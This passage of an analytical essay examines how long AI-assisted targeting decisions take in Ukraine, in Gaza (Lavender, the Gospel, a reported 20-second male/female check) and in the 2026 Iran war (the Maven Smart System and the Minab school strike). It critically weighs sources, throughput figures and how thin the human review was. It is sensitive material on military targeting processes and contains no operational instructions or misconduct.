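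Not every Russian strike was slow. In the same period, Russian artillery working with a drone hit a Ukrainian battery that was still orienting itself. Speed depended largely on whether a drone or a radio direction finder had located the target. CEPA blames the slow cases on too few drones and satellites, slow analysis, broken communications and unclear responsibilities. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans say the Russians also had less need to be quick, because they had enough shells to bombard a whole area.

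The best figures for the later speed of Russian artillery come from a RUSI article that draws on interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and appears to date from 2023. When the system worked, a Russian targeting cycle took three minutes, while other cycles took 30. Ukrainian artillery officers said the Russians were very fast when they combined drones with radar that traces shells back to the gun that fired them.

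Soldiers under fire can't tell when the enemy detected them or gave the order to fire. They can only count from when they noticed a drone, or guessed that one had seen them, until the shells landed. Their estimates therefore include the shells' flight time and may leave out the time between being detected and starting to count.

Another change was the Lancet, a drone that carries a warhead and can search or wait for about 40 minutes before diving at a target. Russian crews usually pair it with a scout drone that can fly for four hours. The scout's operator finds the target, keeps it in view until the Lancet arrives, watches the strike and orders another if it fails. In 2024, Russian units typically shelled a position first, then sent Lancets or similar drones one after another until one hit. If the drones also failed, they might use laser-guided shells. The time to the first shot is therefore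 a poor measure of how long such an attack lasts.

A reliable number for 2026 is harder to find. In 2024, CEPA concluded that Russia was closing the gap between sensors and weapons at short range, but that progress varied greatly between units. It also warned that overlapping targeting networks could interfere with each other and slow the assignment of missions. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026) describes a faster pace of strikes behind the Ukrainian front since late 2025, but this could come from using more drones, without any single strike being quicker. "From hours to minutes" fairly describes the trend, but some units already needed only minutes in 2022, and later times ranged from 3 to 30 minutes.

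### The reported times side by side

An arrow in the table separates an old time from a new one. The last column concerns how well the evidence supports the number.

| Chain | Start event | Stop event | Weapon | Reported time | Date | Source | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta, whole army | Target detected | Strike data passed on | Any | Up to 72 hours → about 2 min | 2025 | Epstein | Weak: one official, no method given |
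| Delta, one battalion | Unit reports position | First rounds fired | Artillery | At least 20 min → 3–5 min | 2026 | Méheut and Konovalova | Moderate: clear end points, but one officer |
| GIS Arta | Location received | Attack begins | Mainly artillery | 20 min → 1–2 min | May 2022 | The Asia Business Daily | Weak: second-hand, no known measurement |
| GIS Arta | Fire requested | Trigger pulled | Artillery | 20 min → 30 sec | May 2022 | Low | Weak: a Twitter thread |
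| Direct satellite delivery | Probably image taken | Image on soldier's device | None yet | Hours or days → as little as 15 min | 2026 | UNITED24 Media | Moderate as a best case |
| Direct satellite delivery | Search begins | Target hit | Drones | Up to 90 percent shorter | 2026 | UNITED24 Media | Weak: providers and participants |
| FPV flight | Launch | Target reached | FPV drone | As little as 3 min | 2025 | Epstein | Moderate as a best case |
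| FPV already in the air | Target detected | Target destroyed | FPV drone | 80 sec | 2024 | UAS Vision | One engagement |
| Russian artillery | Target detected | Fire mission | Artillery | Up to 4 hours | 2022 | CEPA | Moderate: several Russian reports |
| Russian artillery | Target detected | Fire | Artillery | Close to 3 hours in some cases | 2022 | Kaushal and Cranny-Evans | Weak to moderate: soldiers' memories |
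| Russian artillery | Not defined ("targeting cycle") | Probably impact | Artillery | 3 min at best, others 30 | About 2023 | RUSI | Moderate: interviews, unclear start |

### What the shared map replaces

James Andreasen, a US Army warrant officer who spent six months with the American command that supports Ukraine, explains the time saving in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. In the US Army's usual process, the crew that spots a target reports it upward. An intelligence section checks the report, a headquarters ranks the target against others, and another cell chooses a weapon before the order goes back down. Along the way, soldiers may have to send screenshots, switch between networks and type the same coordinates into several programs. The Ukrainian volunteers had a similar problem in 2014, when drone sightings reached the guns through a chain of radio calls and the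 target had often gone by the time anyone could fire.

Delta keeps each report in one place for people to view. Suppose a drone films a howitzer under some trees. Avengers, a program that scans video from many drones, marks it as a probable vehicle. A person looks at the image, labels it only as precisely as the evidence allows, for instance as "howitzer", "car" or "unknown", and publishes it on the map. Everyone with permission sees the same record, with the coordinates, time, image and name of whoever reported it.

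Several people can now work at the same time. The drone crew keeps watching while an analyst compares earlier sightings and a strike crew checks whether it has the range and the right warhead. To find out whether the howitzer has moved, the strike crew can ask the drone crew directly instead of asking a headquarters that read the drone crew's summary.

Most of the time saved this way is probably waiting time. If a report passes through four desks, waits 15 minutes at each and takes one minute to read each time, the total is 64 minutes, of which people spend four considering the target. Removing three desks saves 48 minutes, of which 45 are waiting and three are human attention to the target.

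Those three minutes can still matter, because one of the three readers might have known that the farm in the picture was in civilian use or that a friendly unit had moved there overnight. The review in Kyiv was a stage of this kind, and former intelligence officials told The Wall Street Journal that cutting out such intermediaries makes soldiers more likely to act on wrong information. Andreasen, who wants the US Army to buy Delta, also acknowledges that an out-of-date position or a weak identification can send a perfectly working drone to the wrong place. But the shared record gives the remaining readers more information than a radio call did, because they can open the video and see what earlier observers thought.

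The Avengers software adds very little time. Ukraine's defence ministry reports that it detects an item in 2.2 seconds on average and finds 70 percent of the equipment visible in the video. The 70 percent figure doesn't measure how often the software marks something harmless. The 2.2 seconds end before a person looks at the picture, so they don't limit how long that person can take.

George Gurrola and Martayn Van de Wall, two US Army officers who have worked with the same command, write in another Modern War Institute article that the "sensor-to-shoot window" in Ukraine has shrunk. They mean the time the Ukrainians have to strike an identified target before it slips out of reach. The Russians have shortened it by moving fast, using bad weather, and hiding behind nets and thermal blankets, so the window can shrink even if the Ukrainians strike no faster than before.

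### Who approves a strike

People close to the front still decide whether to attack. According to Andreasen, Ukrainian commanders delegate that decision to the lowest level that can act. The commander responsible for an area can attack a valid target there with any available weapon. Higher headquarters set priorities, boundaries and restrictions, and can watch and redirect the effort, but they don't have to approve each strike.

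Published accounts match this. In an example from Gurrola and Van de Wall, an antenna picks up Russian radio traffic, a drone finds a camouflaged vehicle at the spot, and analysts check it against other intelligence. A battle captain, the officer who runs a command post's current operations, then reviews the target and sends an attack drone. In a bunker that New York Times reporters visited, an assault regiment's duty officer entered a Russian soldier's coordinates, and later passed the location and video of the failed attack to drone teams from two other units. The regiment's commander was watching the same screens. The reporters don't describe a separate approval, which may mean the commander had approved attacks on any Russian soldier in that area in advance.

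None of these accounts gives the time taken for approval, and the Khartiia figure sets only a rough upper limit on it. The fastest case is three minutes. If we assume that the gun crew needs 90 seconds to load and aim, and waits for approval before starting, the approving officer and everyone who handles the data share the other 90 seconds. The officer can have almost the whole three minutes if the crew prepares the gun while the officer is still studying the video. As at Yuma, the limit doesn't cover anything the commander approved beforehand.

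The sources also don't report how long anyone spends checking for civilians. Andreasen suggests that exercises should measure the time from detection to a correct decision to attack. This would be much more useful than the times in the table, since a wrong decision can be very fast. Ukraine instead rewards successful drone strikes with points that units can exchange for funding or equipment. Gurrola and Van de Wall call this scheme controversial and say it encourages speed and lethality.

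### The minutes after the order

The sensor-to-shooter time usually ends with the order to attack, but someone can sometimes still call off the attack after that. Suppose an officer orders a strike at 12:05. If a howitzer fires at once, nobody can call the shell back, even though it may fly for more than a minute. If an FPV drone takes off instead and needs three minutes to arrive, its pilot can see the target and turn away until shortly before 12:08, which extends the decision window by almost three minutes.

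Sometimes the most important judgement has to be made during the flight. Relevant Science (2025) reproduces a report about a Ukrainian FPV team in the basement of an abandoned house. Another crew had just hit a Russian howitzer, and the team's mission was to inspect the damage, find survivors and kill them. Nobody could have chosen a particular man before the drone took off. The pilot searched on live video with about five minutes of battery left, while his team leader followed the flight on two tablets and spoke to a distant lieutenant through a laptop. The law of war protects soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight, and whether a survivor was protected could depend on what they saw in those five minutes.

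A late look at a target can change the outcome. *Ukraine’s Guerrilla Drone Warfare Is Spurring a US Military Shift*, from UNITED24 Media, describes a Russian soldier lying in a field who crossed his arms in front of a drone to signal surrender. The drone dropped water and a note, then led him to Ukrainian soldiers, who took him prisoner. It was hovering, which gave its operator time to react. A pilot in the last seconds of a dive has much less time and is also busy steering.

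The extra time mostly goes to the pilot. The officer who ordered the attack can use it only by watching the same video and reaching the pilot in time. A pilot with an order, a dying battery and points to earn may also look harder for the target than for reasons to spare it. None of the sources report how often pilots break off an attack, so the length of the window doesn't show how much they use it.

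Automation can shorten the time a pilot has to call off an attack. Some drones can lock on to a target that a person has selected and follow it on their own during the final approach, which helps when jamming cuts the radio link. Andreasen reports that experienced pilots often prefer to steer by hand, because they hit more often and notice when the lock has jumped to the wrong object. If the link fails after the drone has locked on, the pilot can no longer call off the attack, even though the drone is still in the air.

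## Gaza: target production and the reported 20-second review

The best-known time from the war in Gaza is 20 seconds, which is how long an Israeli officer said he spent checking one name on a list, possibly long before anyone dropped a bomb. It is therefore not a sensor-to-shooter time, and neither are the other well-known Gaza figures, which count the names or buildings the software proposed. The Army's figure from Yuma is also 20 seconds, but it covers a whole chain of sensors, software and people.

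The war began after Hamas-led militants attacked Israel on 7 October 2023 and killed around 1,200 people. Much of what the public knows about the software comes from two investigations by the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call. The first, *‘A mass assassination factory’* (November 2023), drew on seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. The second, *‘Lavender’* (2024), drew on six intelligence officers who had served in the war. The sources are anonymous, and some are identified by an initial.

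### From a name or a building to a strike

Lavender reportedly rated how likely people were to be militants. Its developers gave it data on known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it learned which characteristics they shared. It then searched for those characteristics in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, gives examples of what could raise the rating in such a system, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months. Officers chose the rating above which a person became a potential target.

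The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings as targets, including the homes of suspected militants. It may not be limited to buildings, since OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) also lists individual fighters and rocket launchers among its possible targets. The software sends its recommendation to an analyst. If the analyst accepts it, a senior officer adds the target to the target bank, according to The Jerusalem Post. Bloomberg Law's *Israel Quietly Puts AI Systems at Center of Military Operations* (2023) describes another program, Fire Factory, which can then calculate bomb loads, assign approved targets to aircraft and propose a schedule.

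For a suspected junior militant on Lavender's list, the officers described roughly this sequence:

1. Lavender gives him a rating above the threshold.
2. An officer checks that the target is a man.
3. Someone adds him to a tracking program, such as one called "Where's Daddy?", which sends an alert when he seems to have entered his home.
4. Staff choose a bomb and consider how many civilians the strike may kill.
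5. The air force bombs the house, usually at night.

The reported 20-second review was the second step. The man might not come home for hours or days afterwards, and somebody could have rechecked his file during that wait, so the time available to decide could be much longer than the review. One officer described putting hundreds of names into the tracking system and waiting to see whom they could kill.

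### Who said "20 seconds"

The 20-second figure comes from a senior officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. He joined the army immediately after 7 October and served in a target operation room. "I would invest 20 seconds for each target at this stage", he said, adding that he did dozens a day. At this stage, he was checking whether suspected junior militants on Lavender's list were male or female. The army assumed that any woman on the list was a mistake, because the armed wings have no women. B. said it doesn't take long to tell a male voice from a female one, which suggests that he listened to a recording or a phone call.

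The sources' accounts of when this happened don't fit together well. According to the officers, the army gave permission about two weeks into the war to adopt Lavender's results without examining the intelligence behind them. B. said officers at first checked the results for mistakes, and later checked only the target's sex. But another officer, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two. If E. is right, few of those strikes can have come after the permission. A third source said the tracking list grew to tens of thousands of people a few weeks later, when Israeli brigades entered Gaza. The sources said the army had stopped producing junior targets in this way by April 2024.

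The evidence for what officers checked is stronger than the evidence for how long the check took. Only B. gave a duration, but other officers also said that confirming the target's sex was the only human check on a junior militant's identity before the bombing.

+972 Magazine's later article *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* makes the 20 seconds sound more general by attributing them to "intelligence officers" in the plural. The Guardian's article on the six officers' testimony, which Ednews reproduces, attributes the 20 seconds to one officer and the remark that the machine "did it coldly" to another. In +972's earlier account, B. said both. In either account, the figure is one person's estimate from memory.

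B. also said that permission to bomb still depended on an examination of the expected civilian harm, which the 20 seconds don't include. Nobody has reported how long that examination took, and it may have been brief too. Two officers said that instead of weighing each case, the army accepted up to a fixed number of civilian deaths for each junior militant. One officer put the limit at 15 and the other at 20. Comparing an estimate with a fixed limit is much quicker than judging whether killing a particular man would justify the expected deaths. B. said that in the first week, staff didn't really count the people in the house at all.

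Soldiers' testimonies collected by the rights group Breaking the Silence and cited by the NZ Herald give some outside support for the looser limits. They put the accepted number at about 15 civilians for one low-ranking Hamas member. A former legal adviser to the military told the same investigation that in 2014 the ratio had been one civilian for one high-ranking member.

The check could catch a woman listed by mistake, but not a man. The officers said that Lavender sometimes marked police officers, civil defence workers, relatives of militants and men who shared a militant's name and nickname. B. described a common error in which the target had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. That man would pass the check because the voice on the phone would be male.

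### 37,000 names, 90 percent and 100 targets a day

B. said Lavender generated 37,000 potential human targets "at its peak". The total changed constantly because it depended on the threshold. It counts everyone on the list, so it doesn't show how many people officers reviewed, approved or bombed. The military said it attacked 15,000 targets of every kind in the first 35 days, so it can't have struck everyone on a list of that length by then.

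Before the army gave its broad permission, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's targets by hand and found that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. If that rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 were wrong even by the army's own standard. With a sample of 300, chance would usually shift the result by no more than three or four percentage points.

A changing threshold is a bigger problem, because a sample drawn at a high threshold can't show how many mistakes a lower one lets through. B. said that officers lowered the threshold on days with too few targets, and that when they defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the software brought up police and civil defence staff. It is also unclear what the 90 percent measures. +972 Magazine describes it in one place as affiliation with Hamas and in another as membership of its military wing. These are different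 because Hamas ran Gaza's government, so many people worked for it without fighting.

The figure of 100 targets a day predates the war. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the general staff, gave it in a 2023 interview, which +972 Magazine quotes in its report on the Gospel. He was describing Israel's 11-day operation in Gaza in May 2021, and said the army had at times in the past produced 50 targets a year. The new rate is 730 times the old one, but this compares a few days of fighting with some of the slowest years. Kochavi was also describing the output of the Targets Administrative Division, which the army set up in 2019 with hundreds of officers and soldiers, so the software can't account for the whole increase.

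A high daily rate doesn't show that anyone rushed. If 200 people in such a division each worked eight hours a day, 100 targets a day would leave 16 person-hours per target. But one member of the division told +972 that they worked quickly from a checklist, with no time to examine a target in depth, and felt that superiors judged them by how many targets they produced. A former officer said that someone would look at each of the Gospel's targets before an attack but didn't need to spend long on it, though neither source gave a specific time.

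The army needed more targets because it was striking faster. It hit about 136 targets a day during the 11-day war in 2021 (1,500 in total) and about 430 a day in the first 35 days of the new war. According to intelligence sources, the air force had run out of targets of military value in earlier operations after ten days to three weeks of 100 to 200 strikes a day.

### The Israeli military's reply

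The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected the officers' account in a reply to The Guardian, published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), and called some of the claims "baseless in fact". It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the military could attack. It denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. It said that its directives require analysts to examine targets independently, and that its procedures require a separate assessment of military advantage and civilian harm for each target.

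Some of the IDF's reply is compatible with B.'s account, because the IDF described what its directives require and B. described what officers did. These could both be accurate if officers ignored the directives, or if their superiors accepted a voice check as the independent examination. The IDF did not give a typical review time or the share of names that analysts rejected, either of which would have addressed the 20-second claim.

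The military's denial that it uses AI to predict who is a terrorist is harder to accept. Ynet reported that in 2023, before the war, an officer known as Colonel Yoav, who ran Unit 8200's AI centre, said in a public talk that one of the centre's tools could pick out dangerous individuals from a pool of people in seconds. In footage of the talk obtained by +972 Magazine, he spoke of ranking the results and setting a threshold for attack. He was discussing the tool's use in 2021, so he may have meant a forerunner of Lavender. He also stressed that people made the final decisions. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the IDF doesn't appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

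Computer logs could settle much of the dispute by showing when an analyst opened a file, whether they looked at the intelligence behind the rating, when they approved or rejected the name, and whether anyone checked it again. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders can't fully judge the claims unless the IDF gives full access to its systems. For now, the testimony is good evidence that a minimal check existed, because several officers described it, B. admitted his own part in it, and another source defended it. But six people's accounts can't establish how often the army used it or how long it took on average. The IDF's statement is evidence of the written rules, but only weak evidence of whether staff followed them.

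Later evidence is more about the quality of the data than the length of the review. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. A Fortune investigation (2025), based on internal documents and interviews with officials and company employees, also describes errors from faulty data and flawed algorithms. Sylvia (2025) gives an account of human targeting closer to the IDF's, in which Lavender helps create a profile that the military then analyses before a possible strike. No logs or second timing of the male/female check seem to have become public by October 2026.

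### Was the review longer before the war?

The public record doesn't seem to contain an earlier time for the same review task, so we can't tell whether the reported 20 seconds was a decrease, as many readers take it to be.

In previous wars, an officer seeking approval to kill someone at home had to cross-check evidence that the target was a senior militant, find his address and contact details, and establish when he was at home. +972 Magazine calls this process "complex and lengthy" but gives no duration.

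The nearest figure comes from Colonel Uri, head of the IDF's digital transformation unit. According to Inquirer's *Israel AI facilitates military operations*, he said in July 2023 that work that once took hours now took minutes, "with a few more minutes for human review". If "a few" means three, B.'s 20-second check took one-ninth as long. But Uri seems to have meant planning air raids, and reviewing a flight schedule is a different job from deciding whether a man is a militant.

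Other large time reductions were in the search for targets. Colonel Yoav said finding dangerous individuals used to take hundreds of hours. A former military leader cited by The Jerusalem Post said software cut the work of searching years of satellite images for signs of a hidden rocket launcher or tunnel from a week to 30 minutes. A faster search could leave analysts more time to examine the results.

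There may be no earlier review time for junior militants. B. said that Israel didn't routinely track them before the war, and other sources said that the army didn't regularly mark their homes for bombing. The fall in review time is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one, because nobody could carry out the old steps in 20 seconds. The size of the fall is unknown. The army also extended these strikes to a class of people it would previously have left off the list.

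### Why the check was so short

The length of the list is the most obvious explanation for the 20-second review. Checking 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes 740,000 seconds, or about 206 hours. The table compares this with longer reviews, assuming eight-hour shifts. The staff numbers are invented, because nobody has published how many officers did this work.

| Review time per name | Total work | With 20 officers | With 100 officers |
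|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | 1.3 days | Under 3 hours |
| 5 minutes | 3,083 hours | 19 days | 4 days |
| 30 minutes | 18,500 hours | 116 days | 23 days |
| 8 hours | 296,000 hours | 1,850 days | 370 days |

One intelligence source, who defended the reliance on Lavender, told +972 Magazine that in war "there is no time to incriminate every target", meaning to build a case against each person. There wouldn't have been time to spend a full working day on each person, but 20 officers could have spent five minutes on every name in less than three weeks. Five minutes is enough time to open the file and look for an obvious mistake. B. may also have had time for longer checks. If he checked 50 names a day at 20 seconds each, the checks took less than 17 minutes of his day, although he may have had plenty of other work.

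The army also decided how long the list would be. It had chosen to treat every member of the armed wing as someone it could kill at home, and officers could shorten or lengthen the list by changing the threshold. The size of the list alone therefore didn't force them to limit the check to 20 seconds.

The officers' own explanations were policy, pressure and trust in the software. As policy, they described an explicit permission to treat Lavender's results almost as orders. The source who saw no time to build a case against everyone defended this, saying that an officer's time was worth spending on a senior commander but not on a junior militant. The same reasoning governed the choice of weapon, since officers said they used cheap unguided bombs on junior men to save the expensive ones. (The IDF says that the clear majority of its munitions were precision-guided.)

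There is also good evidence that officers were under pressure to produce targets. B. said that superiors shouted at his team to bring more, and another officer added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative one day because the number of attacks had dropped. This pressure helps explain why officers kept extending the list instead of using a quiet day to check the names already on it.

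Officers' trust in the system is harder to separate from army policy. B. said the system had "proven itself", and that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This may be automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it adequately. But the army had already made that trust part of its procedure after the sample of several hundred names, so even a sceptical officer would not have been required to check further.

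The most direct explanation for the 20 seconds is the army's policy, which determined what the officer had to check. An officer who only has to establish whether a voice is male will finish in seconds, even with an hour available. More staff or a shorter target list would have changed little unless the army had also told officers to examine the evidence that the man was a militant. Zach Campbell, a surveillance researcher at Human Rights Watch, told +972 Magazine that the technology was a problem but that how the army used it was a matter of human decisions.

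### How fast Israeli forces strike

Israeli forces have also published how long some strikes took, mostly for air support to soldiers on the ground. Such support is dynamic targeting, and there is no evidence that the names on Lavender's list went through the same process.

The clearest figure is in the IDF's *Record Time* (2023), a press release from two weeks into the ground operation. Among about 5,000 strikes, the shortest time from a call to a strike was six minutes. The release gives no average. The Jerusalem Post reported the figure as six minutes "from detection to attack", but the IDF measured from the call. A soldier may see a gunman in a window several minutes before calling for an aircraft, and the IDF's figure leaves out those minutes.

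For the 2014 war, Daily Alert reports that close air support came within 30 minutes of when the ground force's request data was first received, and in many cases within 20. The air force wanted to reduce this to ten minutes. It beat that goal at least once, with the six-minute time, but that was a record, while the 20 or 30 minutes were ordinary performance.

By 2026 the claimed times were shorter and less exact. The Jerusalem Post writes that air support often arrives "within seconds or minutes", when it once took hours. The claim of hours is hard to reconcile with the 20 to 30 minutes reported from 2014, unless it refers to an earlier period or slower requests. "Seconds" could apply only if an aircraft was already overhead and timing began late in the process, since a bomb released at 6,000 metres takes about 35 seconds to fall. The article also says that ground forces requested 23,860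 immediate strikes in Gaza and Lebanon, but that figure doesn't show how quickly the strikes came.

Ynet's *The bots struck at dawn* quotes a claim that an entire process takes less than a minute with a digital command system and drones. In the example, a drone detects an enemy truck and the operator receives a prompt to decide whether to strike it. If the minute ends with that prompt, it doesn't include the time the operator takes to decide. The example also isn't clearly from Gaza.

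In the six-minute case, the people handling the request had that long to understand the call, approve the strike and direct an aircraft, although the soldiers who made the call may have watched the target for much longer.

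## Iran in 2026: a thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, and US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. This is the best-known number from the war, and it measures throughput, like the 100 targets a day from Gaza, although the Gaza figure counts targets added to a list rather than targets hit. The average of one target every 86 seconds is not how long anyone had to decide, because many people worked at the same time and much of the choosing happened before the war.

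### Strikes, targets and days

The first day wasn't typical. US forces had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, according to the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*. Excluding the first day's thousand, that is about 4,500 in ten days, or 450 a day. Planners put as much as they could into the opening hours because they wanted to paralyse Iran's military before it could respond.

Because the pace of strikes fell, a 48-hour count well below 2,000 doesn't contradict a count of 1,000 in the first 24 hours. If US forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day and 450 on the second, for example, the 48-hour count would be 1,450.

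Counts can also differ in what they cover. An Israeli official told the Washington Post that Israel had carried out more than 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets, or almost two strikes per target. At that ratio, 800 strikes in the first 12 hours would mean only about 450 targets. A joint US-Israeli total would also include Israel's targets. A count for 12 or 48 hours is comparable to the "more than 1,000" only if it counts targets rather than strikes and covers only US forces.

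CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the first day's total as ten times what was possible before the US military had its current targeting software. That implies an earlier limit of about 100 targets a day, but the article gives no source for it. The number of targets a force can hit in a day also depends on how many aircraft and missiles it has within reach, so the software alone can't explain the total.

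### Targets prepared before the war

The US military doesn't appear to have published how many of the 1,000 targets it had prepared in advance and how many it found once the bombing began. Officials' accounts suggest that most were prepared. A former senior defence official told the Washington Post that the United States had been drawing up plans and targets for a war with Iran for decades. The Defense Intelligence Agency keeps a database of thousands of possible targets, each with a number and an agency responsible for updating its record. The Israeli military says the two countries spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites before the war, and many of the locations came from Israeli intelligence. Planners added hundreds more targets in the last weeks before the war.

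Staff must have found some targets during the fighting, since missile launchers move and commanders want to hit what survives. The artificial intelligence in the US system is designed mostly for unknown or moving targets, according to Albergotti (2026) in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. The share of newly found targets probably rose after the first day, as staff worked through the prepared list, but nobody has given a number.

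The split matters because the main danger with a prepared target is outdated information, while with a newly found one it is hasty identification.

### How the Maven Smart System works

The Maven Smart System is the US military's main targeting and command software. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring artificial intelligence to its forces. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over as the main contractor. By May 2025 the software reportedly had more than 20,000 users. Militaries call this kind of software a decision-support system because it gathers data, suggests targets or plans, and passes them to people for approval.

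CSIS pieced together how it works from public demonstrations, Palantir's documents and a book by Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. Suppose an Iranian missile launcher is parked in a ravine.

1. **Data feeds.** The software collects drone video, radar images, intercepted signals and written reports on one map. At US Central Command, it drew on 179 sources in 2024 and has added more since.
2. **Machine detections.** An image-recognition program finds the launcher in a live video or satellite feed, draws a yellow box around it and labels it.
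3. **Human validation.** An analyst looks at the picture and confirms or rejects the label.
4. **Nomination.** A user moves the launcher into a queue of potential targets for military leaders to consider.
5. **Ranked weapon options.** The software lists the aircraft and missiles that could hit it and ranks them, for example by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user compares them and chooses one. The target and the weapon together form a course of action, meaning a proposed plan.
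6. **Approval and order.** Legal advisers review the target and a commander approves it, usually a three-star general or admiral, though a sensitive target may go higher. A user can then order the strike from the same screen.
7. **Assessment.** Staff watch the result on the live feeds, and AI tools help them evaluate it.

Much of the time saved comes from no longer moving data by hand. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this work used to take eight or nine separate systems. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that staff used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. In an eight-hour shift, 3 percent is about 14 minutes. If software did all the gathering, staff could use the saved hours to examine each target more closely, or they could spend the same time per target as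 before and handle about 33 times as many. The number of targets struck doesn't show which they did.

The validation in the third step covers only what the object is. An analyst who confirms that the yellow box contains a launcher has not yet settled whether a strike would be lawful or would harm civilians. A building from an old list may skip this step, because it can enter the software as a finished record, with coordinates and a description written years earlier, and there is no new detection for the analyst to confirm.

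Since late 2024, Palantir has also been able to offer large language models on the military's secret networks, starting with Claude, made by the AI company Anthropic. Analysts can ask such a model questions in ordinary language, or use it to summarise documents, search thousands of detections for patterns over time, and help draft courses of action. When the Pentagon used Claude in the Iran war, it was already planning to replace the model because Anthropic had refused to drop its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

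### What it means to "process" 5,000 targets

Manson also gave the most quoted figures for Maven's capacity. The system could process around 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 a day with them, according to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). In her book, an anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, similarly said that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition.

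Neither GZERO Media nor CSIS says where the processing starts or ends. It probably means moving possible targets through some of the steps before a strike is authorised, because GZERO Media places the gain in speed in the "find and fix" part of the cycle. It can't mean striking them, because US forces hit 5,500 targets in about the first eleven days, little more than the software could supposedly process in one day.

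The figures don't show that people examined 5,000 targets a day either. Manson thinks the process now moves so fast that people are losing the ability to verify or cross-check, and she describes an artillery targeter who found himself clicking "accept" again and again.

Manson's first figure, about 1,000 targets a day, is what the software could process before it had language models. US forces struck about the same number on the first day of the war, when the software already had language models. If the 5,000 figure is right, the first day used about a fifth of the software's capacity. Something other than its speed must then have limited the number of strikes, such as the supply of aircraft and missiles, the number of worthwhile targets, or the time people needed to approve them.

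### "Hours and sometimes even days into seconds"

On 11 March Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in a video that AI could now cut some processes from "hours and sometimes even days" to seconds, and that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes both remarks at the start of a report on military software. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave senators a similar assurance in the spring, according to *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026).

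Admiral Cooper didn't name the processes, but he had just been talking about sifting large amounts of data, so the seconds probably refer to searching and sorting. Other accounts of the war give different times for different work. One is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times.

| Source | Work covered | Before | With the software |
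|---|---|---|---|
| Admiral Cooper, quoted by CSET | "Processes", probably searching data | Hours or days | Seconds |
| Los Angeles Times | Much of the work of preparing lists of proposed targets | Hours | Several minutes |
| Albergotti | Planning strikes | Hours or days | Minutes |
| Washington Post | Battle planning | Weeks | "Real-time" |

The second row is the most useful because it is for a specific step, preparing a target list. That step includes assessing how each target fits the operation's aims, which requires judgement. But the figure covers a whole list, and nobody has said how many targets were on it. It also excludes the later reviews.

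No source reports how long it took to validate a detection, complete the legal review or get the commander's approval. Admiral Cooper's assurance about human decisions could therefore be true whether commanders spent seconds or days on each target. Lyngaas reports that the law makes commanders responsible for their targeting decisions but sets no explicit limits on where in the kill chain they may use AI.

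Some work had not been shortened to seconds. The military plans its daily air missions on a decades-old 72-hour cycle, and CSET's report, published after Admiral Cooper's remarks, describes a shorter cycle as something software could make possible.

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, two US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab, a town in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 teachers.

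The school building had once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images show that by 2016 a barrier separated it from the base and it had its own entrance. A picture from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and playground markings. The main US intelligence database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst noticed changes there as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to that database. Before the war, someone loaded the old record into Maven along with other potential targets, and the site was among the targets recommended for the first day.

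Accounts differ on how old the information was. Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times finding that targeting staff relied on satellite images about seven years old, which did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the 2018 picture, which is older and does show it. CNN reported that much of the intelligence behind the war's opening targets was more than ten years old, which would fit better with that picture. Or staff may have had newer images and not recognised what they saw.

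Sensor-to-shooter time is useless for judging this strike. If timing starts with the original intelligence, the strike took more than a decade. The decision window was also long, because anyone with a current picture could have recognised the school at any time in the ten years before the attack. We don't know the review time.

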